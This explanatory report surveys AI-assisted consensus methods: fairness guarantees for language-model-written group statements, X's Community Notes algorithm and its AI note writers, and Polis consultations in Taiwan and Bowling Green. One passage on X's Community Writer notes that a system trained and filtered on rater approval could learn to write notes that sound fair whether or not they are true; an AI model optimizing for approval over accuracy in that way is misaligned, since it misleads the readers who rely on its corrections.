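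No real person ranked any of these statements. The researchers also compared the rules on existing datasets of real preferences and found the same order, with Borda the best of the standard rules. However, those datasets weren't about AI-written text.

The guarantee covers only the rankings that people, or a model acting for them, supply. Random mistakes by a model may do limited damage, since it usually takes a whole group ranking a statement low to block it. But a model that misreads everyone in a minority in the same way could cancel that minority's veto altogether. Small groups can avoid this problem by removing drafts themselves. With 20 drafts and five people, each person would take about four turns.

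### Building fairness into each word

Voting on finished drafts cannot help a minority if the model never writes a draft that the minority would want. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, therefore apply a fairness rule while the model writes the statement.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the process stops when the statement is complete. Each person is represented by a language model prompted with their written opinion. This model gives every possible next token a probability, and a higher probability counts as a better fit with the person's view. The person's utility for a statement is the product of the probabilities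 of its tokens.

The guarantee applies to a lottery over complete statements. A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no group would do better by taking its share of the probability and using it as it liked. For example, two people out of five could choose any lottery for 40% of the time, but would get nothing the rest of the time.

Suppose statement A is worth 1 to three people and 0 to the other two, and B is worth the reverse. Always choosing A is not in the core, because the two could use their 40% share of the probability to get B. The lottery that maximizes the Nash product chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and neither group can do better using only its own share. If the model can also write a compromise C, worth 0.7 to everyone, maximizing the Nash product means choosing C every time. Lotteries that maximize the Nash product are always in the core. Once the program has found such a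 lottery, it can generate the text token by token, choosing each next token in proportion to the total probability of the statements that continue that way.

"Ex ante" means before the draw. If A and B are the only options and the draw selects A, two people get a statement they think is worthless. Although they had a fair chance, they would be unlikely to call the result common ground.

The calculation also requires a list of every possible statement. With just two choices for each of 50 tokens, there are about a million billion statements. Blair and Larson tested the lottery on a toy problem with three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. No group could improve on the Nash lottery. When the statement with the highest total utility was always chosen instead, groups had more to gain as opinions became more polarized. For longer texts, Blair and Larson suggest choosing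 whole blocks of tokens at once. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and they prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the discarded statements include one that everybody would have liked.

### Searching for a single statement

When a group needs one statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the best one by maximin, using each person's model to evaluate the text. They use two search methods, neither of which comes with a guarantee. One looks a few tokens ahead, takes the first step of the best continuation, and repeats. The other, beam search, keeps several promising beginnings and extends them all. Looking ahead matters because a program that considers only the next token tends to choose vague words, while a longer search can find a contentious opening that a later qualification makes acceptable.

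They scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off person's model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so lower is better. A score of 3 roughly means the model gave each token a one-in-three chance. The first test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. A later test used five questions and a different writing model, Gemma, with either Gemma or Llama as the scorer.

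| Method | First test | Later test, scored by Gemma | Later test, scored by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 |
| Looking a few tokens ahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 |
| Best of several full drafts | 6.35 (4 drafts) | 7.43 (50 drafts) | 7.58 (50 drafts) |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, run on the same model | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 |

In the first test, the word-by-word methods were far ahead. In the later test, writing 50 full drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one did at least as well as the word-by-word methods. The Habermas Machine was at a disadvantage throughout because the other methods selected text using nearly the same score that the researchers used to judge the results.

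It is also doubtful that the score captures what people want. Blair and Larson compared a model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings and found a fairly low correlation, although it rose when the model saw more of what each person had written. Plain, predictable wording can also improve the score. In a trial with comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search produced a statement calling for a community "inclusive and welcoming to all residents", which scored 3.29 (lower is better). The Habermas Machine's procedure produced one that mentioned traffic cameras and renters' rights, which scored 14.08.

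The lottery depends even more on these probabilities. If someone's model gives each token of a 50-token statement a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4, her utility for the statement becomes 70,000 times as high. No one's satisfaction changes that much, so although the ex-ante core is a guarantee about the models, it implies very little about the people they represent.

### Publishing several statements

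A single statement may not represent a deeply divided group well. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model writes a short set of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The procedure first finds the statement that would get the highest possible rating from at least 20 people. It assigns that statement to the 20 who like it most, then repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on. GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at working out which people belonged together, so the researchers used a clustering program to form the groups.

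If the model performs its task perfectly, the set satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that if any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 5, whether or not the model writes it, at least one of them is assigned to a statement that he or she rates at least 5. When the model writes the statement for which the first of these 20 is set aside, all 20 are still waiting, so it could write the one they all like. Whatever it writes must therefore have at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The person set aside is among the 20 who like that statement most, so he or she rates it at least 5.

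This guarantees something to only one member of the group, so 19 members of a group of 20 might still be ignored. The equal shares also add some protection. Without them, a set of three statements could give two statements to one third of the population and only one to the other two-thirds, as long as everyone approved of something in the set.

### How well people felt represented

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and generated five statements from the answers. Another 100 people, matched to the population by age, sex and race, then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 raters to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Seventy-five of the 100 raters said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly".

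Four of the five statements were about privacy and control over one's data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. The repetition seems to reflect real agreement, because 72 of the first 100 people had raised privacy or user control unprompted. Such agreement also makes the topic an easy test for a method meant to represent people who disagree.

A second pilot covered a harder topic, abortion. Again 100 people supplied opinions and a new 100 rated five statements, this time on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". Of the raters, 84 chose one of the top two ratings, "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". But five statements that GPT-4o wrote without the procedure did nearly as well, with 78 people choosing one of the top two ratings. The pilots show that a language model can represent a varied public in a few paragraphs,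 but they give little evidence that the procedure behind the guarantee improves the result.

### When the predictions are wrong

The procedure used ratings predicted by GPT-4o instead of asking the people whose opinions went into the statements to rate them. In the abortion data, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time.

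In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how such errors affect the guarantee. If no prediction is off by more than β points, and the model otherwise writes perfectly, a group may end up with a statement 2β points worse than the one it was entitled to. The error counts twice because the statement the group wanted can look β points worse than it is, while the chosen one looks β points better. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also prove that no other method could promise a smaller loss from wrong ratings. If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible one, a group must be twice as large to be sure of protection.

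This is the only one of the three guarantees with a proven limit on the harm from bad predictions. That limit depends on the largest error, which could be much larger than the average of 0.93. If a single prediction could be off by three points, the permitted loss would be six points, the full length of the scale, and the guarantee would offer no protection.

The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, in which everyone has an equal share. With 80 people and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. Boehmer and colleagues tried this on three sets of drug reviews and on the Bowling Green comments. The average rating was between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, higher than for any of four simpler methods. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, which was instructed to reason before answering. These ratings correlated only weakly with the predictions GPT-4o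 had made about the same people during the procedure, so the ratings, the predictions or both must often have been wrong.

As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues sensibly propose letting people vote on the set of statements before anyone adopts it. A vote would reveal a group whose views the model had misread, though it can't show that no better set exists.

### Why a set of statements is not yet a decision

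Five statements about abortion can contradict one another, so a legislature may not be able to enact them all. Lawmakers can learn from the set which views people hold and roughly how common each one is, but somebody still has to choose between them. Chooi and colleagues point out that a set can satisfy a minority without reflecting common ground, because the minority gets a statement of its own.

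Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that even a single AI-written statement shouldn't bind anyone. In their view, a public has no single will that exists before a procedure measures it, and a different procedure would give a different picture. They would use these statements to help people see where they agree and reconsider their own views. They also object that nobody can interpret how a model predicts what each person wants. Blair and Larson likewise say that their statements should not yet serve as binding decisions, and Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform such decisions.

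When a city lets residents choose how to spend part of its budget, it can fund several projects at once, so the decision can be a set of projects. Boehmer and colleagues hope to extend their method to this case, where a like-minded tenth of the residents would have a claim on a tenth of the money. The model would have to invent projects and estimate their costs, which they judged to be beyond GPT-4o. Mistakes would also matter more. If the model got a resident's preferences wrong, that resident would lose a share of the budget instead of a few words in a report.

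## One note under a public post: Community Notes

On the social network X, a misleading post can carry a short note that corrects it or adds context. Every reader sees the same note, including readers who agree with the post. The programme, called Community Notes, began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

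Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes appear. X says its staff can't edit notes, though a post's author can request an additional review. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, but only people rate notes. Unlike a school district, which has to set a timetable, X can leave a post without a note, and about nine in ten proposed notes never appear.

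### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm predicts how each person will rate each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who developed it at Twitter, give the formula in *Birdwatch*:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is higher for people who find most notes helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The program estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and gives similar numbers to people who rate the same notes the same way. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe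 the resulting scale as closely aligned with politics, with the left below zero and the right above it.

The program looks for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for quality and leniency as for viewpoints. So when either quality or viewpoint could explain a note's ratings, the program mostly attributes them to viewpoint.

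A note needs a quality score of at least 0.40 to appear. At −0.08 or below it counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the note's viewpoint score must now also be between −0.5 and 0.5. Before the final scoring, the program drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than about two-thirds of the time.

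Only quality counts towards the 0.40 cutoff because the other terms depend on who rated the note. A high average may just mean the raters were lenient or shared the note's viewpoint. Quality is the support that remains after allowing for both. Despite its name, it measures broad appeal, and the program can't check whether a note is true.

### Two notes with the same average

Suppose 20 people rate each of two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. The overall average is 0.17, the figure Truong and colleagues use to match X's real data.

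| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.50 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0.33 | 0.73 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1 on the left and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.50 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. For note B, it gives 0.17 + 0.73 = 0.90 on both sides. The penalties reduce the quality scores slightly, to 0.32 for A and 0.72 for B, and only B appears.

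Suppose 20 left-leaning people all found a third note helpful and nobody on the right rated it. Its average would be a perfect 1, but its quality would be about 0.14, because the program would attribute most of the support to the raters' shared viewpoint.

### How bridging differs from a vote or a negotiated compromise

A and B would each win a majority vote by 18 to 2. Both would also have passed Birdwatch's original test, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. The newer method uses bridging, which favours content that people who usually disagree rate well. Some opinion-mapping platforms, including Polis, use a related method to find statements with support across groups.

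Bridging can give a few people a lot of power. If the two right-leaning raters had also found note A helpful, its quality would have been about 0.81 and it would have passed easily, so in effect those two decided the outcome for the other 18.

Community Notes raters normally judge a note as it stands, whereas negotiators often trade one point for another to reach a compromise. A writer may leave out an insult or cite a source that both sides trust, but doesn't have to take a position halfway between them. A note can say flatly that a post is false and still appear, as long as people on both sides find it helpful.

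### What notes do to readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested notes in two large survey experiments on Twitter users. The December 2021 experiment had 7,387 participants. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it alone. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

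A second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a smaller reduction in agreement, 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. However, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

People also trust an explanation more than a bare warning. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Drolsbach and colleagues, which found that people trusted fact-checks tailored to a particular post more than generic misinformation flags. This is a reason to explain corrections, but it doesn't show that people trust notes because both sides approved them. Republicans have been more suspicious of warning labels than Democrats, and in one survey about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Approval from half of Republicans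 looks good by comparison, though the surveys asked different questions.

Notes also make people less likely to spread a post. Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others, and those who saw them were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Among later studies that Miller and colleagues cite, Slaughter and colleagues found a 46% drop in reposts once a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Truong and colleagues say researchers disagree more about how notes affect posts by influential users and how they affect spread in the first hours after posting.

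### Delay and missing notes

Those first hours matter because notes arrive late. Between January 2021 and January 2025, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, and only 8.3% of proposed notes ever did. The rate was still low in June 2026, at 10.85%, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings.

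Most notes that don't appear are undecided rather than rejected. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that 88.5% of notes were still undecided. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

The shortage is worse in small languages. Only 7.76% of notes in Greek appeared, and they had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate.

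A note that appears may later disappear, because its score changes as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes were especially likely to disappear from posts about subjects such as health and politics.

### AI as editor and author

AI can't supply the missing ratings while only people may rate notes, but it can write better notes and write them sooner. *Supernotes* (2024) describes an early attempt to write better ones, a system that merges several notes people have proposed for a post into one. In an experiment, participants found the merged notes more helpful than the best existing notes and preferred their sources, clarity and tone. The Community Notes algorithm also scored the merged notes higher. But the participants were recruited for the study and may not rate notes as X's volunteers do.

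*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, while only people rated them. The ratings would also train the models to write better notes. This resembles RLHF, except that the models would be trained to write notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

X opened note writing to outside AI programs soon afterwards. A new program must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, such as whether their links work. It can then submit notes for rating, and its daily limit rises as more of them succeed, up to 500 notes.

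Li and Bakker ran one of these programs from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Contributors could see which notes were AI-written.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to all readers | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average quality score, using only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

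The human notes appeared more often, but they also had a head start because X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison because the same people rated both kinds, and the AI notes did slightly better there.

AI notes also got better individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, their advantage was about 0.10 among raters in the political centre and on the left, but only about 0.01 among raters on the right.

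### The position in 2026

X's own program, the Community Writer, now writes more of the notes that readers see than all other writers combined. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, measured its output in June 2026.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes shown to all readers | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

Based on these shares, its notes were about one and a half times as likely to appear as everyone else's. Between 7.9% and 10.5% of the posts it wrote about ended up displaying one of its notes, depending on how strongly users had asked for one. Human writers averaged 10.4%, but the comparison favors them because their figure counts only notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings.

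AI writing has added to human writing without replacing it. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a note on display, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human proposals. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which work a little like the Habermas Machine. A language model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The model often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely accepted suggestions based on a contributor's view of what deserves a note. Revision made the notes more helpful, especially when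 people challenged the main claim. Even so, collaborative notes appeared less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. They mostly covered posts that had no other notes.

### True notes on divisive subjects

A rule that requires agreement makes it hard to correct a falsehood that one side wants to believe. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by subject and found that notes on some subjects appeared much more often than notes on others.

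| Subject | Notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Covid and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

These rates don't prove that X is hiding good notes, because people may write worse notes about subjects that make them angry. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarizing subjects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that the rule can therefore suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims. Missing notes can also do harm, since experiments have found that warnings on some false headlines make unmarked ones look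 more accurate.

Wojcik and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately, preferring to miss some good notes rather than show bad ones, because bad notes could damage the programme's reputation. Their survey partly supports this choice: Republicans found notes less helpful, and they also saw the most improvement from bridging. Bridging may also have changed how people take part. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that contributors and notes became less ideologically divided after bridging was introduced in March 2022, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

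This is a good defence of bridging as one source of corrections among several, but a weaker one when bridging replaces the others. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced Community Notes, so a false post that divides its users may now get no correction.

### More than one kind of disagreement

Two conservatives can disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, the note has bridged that disagreement, but an algorithm with a single left–right scale treats them as being on the same side.

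Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether this matters by refitting the model to X's public data, which included 212.9 million ratings. Giving every rater and note a second viewpoint number reduced the typical prediction error by 6% on ratings not used to fit the model. Adding a third number barely helped. They interpret the second number as a measure of trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme values.

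They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that left and right raters hardly disagreed about. X had shown 71.5% of those that were also closest to neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second scale wouldn't get the unpublished notes shown, because their quality scores would stay low. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or only one, which is more lenient.

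Wojcik and colleagues used one scale because a second hardly improved the predictions in their small pilot, and they expected to add more scales as the data grew. Judging by Andreou and Sirivianos's results, there is now enough data to reconsider.

### Raters who coordinate

Because a few raters can stop a note from being shown, an organized group could suppress notes it dislikes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to rate a note on one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note had earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes sometimes disappear without a campaign.

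Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that a small minority of dishonest raters could block helpful notes, or even just those that favoured one side. X's filter for unreliable raters worked when there were few of them, but failed once there were enough to shift the results it used to judge everyone. Real dishonest raters would probably behave less consistently than the simulated ones. X could also watch for a campaign against one side, because fewer of that side's notes would appear.

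### Writing to please the raters

The Community Writer relies on ratings at almost every stage. X trained one of its writing models on notes that people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether drafts will succeed and discards the doubtful ones. After submission, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A system built this way could learn to write notes that sound fair, whether or not they are true.

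One reply is that it is hard to please people who disagree with each other, and they can follow the links to check a note's sources. Miller and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. That study came before the AI writers, though, so it can't show whether notes stay accurate when a program optimizes them for approval. Bridging also can't catch an error that both sides believe.

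Seeking approval also affects which posts get a note. Before writing anything, the Community Writer predicts whether a post is likely to get a successful note. It kept only 17% of the largest group of posts that X offered it. This spares volunteers from rating notes that are unlikely to succeed, but it also makes the Community Writer more likely to skip a false claim about immigration than a cryptocurrency scam. People can still write notes on the posts it skips, though not as quickly.

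X's promise that its staff can't edit notes is less reassuring than it was when only volunteers wrote them. DiResta (2026), who built an AI writer to correct rumours about the US midterm elections, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. The company chooses how to train them and which posts they should attempt. It has published the Community Writer's code, and anyone can build a competitor, but of the 65 AI accounts (including X's own) that had started the entry process, only 19 were still active.

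## Public input into policy drafts: Taiwan and Kentucky

Some governments ask the public for ideas before officials draft a policy, and use software to look for ideas with broad support, a method related to Community Notes. Taiwan has done this since 2015. Bowling Green, Kentucky, did it in 2025 with nearly 8,000 residents and an AI system that summarized what they wrote.

### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source website where people write short statements about an issue and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. They can't reply to a statement except by writing another. The software groups people who vote alike, then uses a form of bridging to look for statements that all the groups support.

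Suppose six people vote on four statements about a ride-hailing app.

| Statement | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 and 4 | Persons 5 and 6 | In favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Anyone with a car may carry paying passengers | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| B. Only licensed taxis may carry paying passengers | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| C. App drivers should pay the same fees as taxi drivers | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 4 of 6 | 0.5 |
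| D. Every paid driver should insure passengers | Agree | Agree | Agree | 6 of 6 | 1 |

Persons 1 and 3 vote the same way on three of the four statements, persons 1 and 5 on two, and persons 3 and 5 on only one. So the software would put persons 1 to 4 in one group and persons 5 and 6 in another, without knowing who drives a taxi. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that does, the same method Anthropic's researchers used for the public's constitution. Statements A and C each have four supporters, but C scores higher because all of A's supporters are in the same group.

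D wins easily, partly because it leaves out who pays for the insurance and how much it must cover. A legislator would still have to decide both.

Voting like this lets thousands of people take part, but Tessler and colleagues point out that it can miss the reasoning behind their views. A vote from someone who has studied taxi insurance for years looks the same in the data as a vote from someone who has just come across the issue.

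### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

Taiwan first used Polis on a large national dispute in 2015, when Uber was paying drivers without taxi licences to carry passengers. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from the civic technology community g0v ran with the government. Participants at first split into camps for and against Uber. As they added more statements, the ones that were popular in both camps concerned safety and equal treatment, such as insurance for passengers and registration for drivers.

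Officials then took these points to a meeting with Uber, taxi associations and experts, which anyone could watch online. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that could take bookings by app and didn't have to be yellow, but whose drivers needed professional licences. So vTaiwan used voting to set the agenda for a face-to-face discussion. The consultation gave officials a list of conditions that both camps accepted, although regulators in other countries arrived at similar conditions without such a consultation.

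### The assembly of March 2024

Taiwan's next well-known exercise was a deliberative poll, described in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. This format surveys a cross-section of the public, gives participants information and time to talk, and then surveys them again.

The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organizers chose participants from the people who replied, matching the population by age, gender and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups were made up of people who worked in digital industries. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 participants stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

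Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. Software from Stanford University chaired the groups by queuing speakers, limiting their time, encouraging quiet members to speak and transcribing the discussion. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says that AI only facilitated and that people had to persuade the others at their table before an idea went any further.

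The surveys asked people to rate each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Suspend AI systems that break information standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
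| Platforms must make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Support for most proposals fell a little, but support for disclosing algorithms, which started at 83%, fell by a third within an afternoon. Perhaps participants heard that scammers could use the details to evade detection, or that companies would object. The ministry compared people only with their own earlier answers, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the handbook, the videos or the experts. Still, officials relying on an ordinary poll would have seen only the initial 83% and missed the drop.

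The assembly was less useful on its first question, whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them. Similarly, the Americans who voted on principles for a chatbot never had to rank them.

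Participants rated the event 8 out of 10 on average, and the share who trusted the ministry rose from 59% to 68%.

### What entered Taiwan's anti-fraud law

The assembly's four official topics covered regulation of large platforms and how platforms should use AI against false information. None was about advertisements, although Tang presents the assembly as Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertisements made with generative AI.

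Taiwan's cabinet approved an anti-fraud package about seven weeks later, on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The resulting law took effect on 31 July (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). According to the legal publisher Chambers, large advertising platforms must keep out fraudulent advertisements, verify who commissions and pays for each one, disclose deepfakes of people, and publish a yearly report on fraud prevention. A platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after a government notice can be fined up to NT$25 million, or about US$780,000 (Taipei Times, 2024). By June 2025 the government was supervising four companies under the law, including the operators of Facebook, Line, TikTok and YouTube (Taipei Times, 2025).

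Some of this matches participants' strong support for labels and fines. But about 90% had supported both before the assembly began, so officials could have learned the same from a poll. The ministry says the results correspond to a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed, and doesn't name any clause that the assembly added or changed. The timing would have allowed the assembly some influence, but it would also have allowed officials to cite the assembly in support of a law they already wanted. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using collective judgments to justify political outcomes after the fact.

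A smaller consequence, easier to trace, came on 17 April, when the ministry discussed the participants' views with international technology companies and the companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI testing centre.

### Bowling Green, 2025

Warren County, Kentucky, has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. Its elected head, Doug Gorman, wanted a 25-year plan for that growth. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* describes an earlier Polis exercise, held in 2018 in the county seat, Bowling Green, with about 2,000 participants.

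The new consultation, called What Could BG Be?, ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. The county organized it with a local consulting firm, InnoEngine, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. According to *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas. The average participant voted on about 131 ideas, only around 3% of the total. Each idea got about 260 votes on average, roughly as many answers as a small opinion poll gets.

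Colin Megill, the founder of Polis, has said that its conversations take a lot of work to moderate and produce very dense results. Jigsaw therefore used Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini models. Apolitical reports that the tool grouped the ideas by theme, picked out the most prominent ones, measured how much agreement each attracted and wrote a report, in minutes instead of days or weeks. The report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

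Gorman found the amount of consensus "gratifying". He told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that redeveloping the riverfront had more than 80% support. Residents also wanted more arts venues and festivals, better roads, and more paths for walking and cycling.

### From a million votes to nine priorities

The AI report went to volunteers who had started working on the plan before the public consultation. Their number had grown from about 40 local leaders at a workshop in 2023 to about 100 people by the summer of 2024. They worked in eight groups, on subjects such as housing, public health and tourism. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), these groups combined the public's ideas with their own and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine then merged the recommendations into nine priorities, with guidance from a steering committee. The county's governing body,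 the Fiscal Court, received the plan on 30 April 2026.

In Bowling Green, thousands of residents voted and about a hundred volunteers deliberated. The volunteers met monthly and, unlike the voters, could hear one another's reasons. They also had far more influence over the text.

Some popular ideas made it into the plan, which calls for riverfront restaurants and parks, more places for live music, and connected greenways. Other parts look more like the work of people in economic development. The first priority is to tell a consistent story about the region, and the second is to attract new kinds of talent, with a concierge service for skilled people considering a move there. Residents may well have wanted these things too, but the plan describes its priorities without giving vote counts, so a reader can't tell which recommendations came from the public.

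Many of the commitments are also tentative. On farmland, for example, the plan's commitment is to "investigate the viability" of a land trust and new zoning. The plan recommends that local organizations turn the priorities into five-year plans with one-year and three-year milestones. MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that the real test would be whether the government acted on the results. So far the county has used them to write the plan, and it is too early to know whether it will build the riverfront. The plan won a national award in 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* (2026).

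### Who took part

About one in nineteen county residents took part. Organizers often describe the turnout as one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the plan covers the whole county. Participants were self-selected, and people with free time or a strong interest in local affairs were more likely to take part. An idea with 80% support on Polis could therefore have much less support among residents who did not participate.

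Taiwan invited people at random by text message, but fewer than 1% of the messages produced a valid reply, which limits how much the random selection helps. The organizers could correct for age, gender and region, but 88% of the participants still had a university degree. About 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workers. Tang describes the assembly as a response to scams, but the people most likely to fall for an online scam may therefore have been underrepresented.

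A later American project combined the two approaches. PBS describes We the People, a national conversation inspired by Bowling Green's, with about 2,500 participants. The organizers chose them at random, five from each congressional district, and balanced the group by age, race, party and education. This group should represent the country better than the visitors to an open website would, although people can still decline the invitation.

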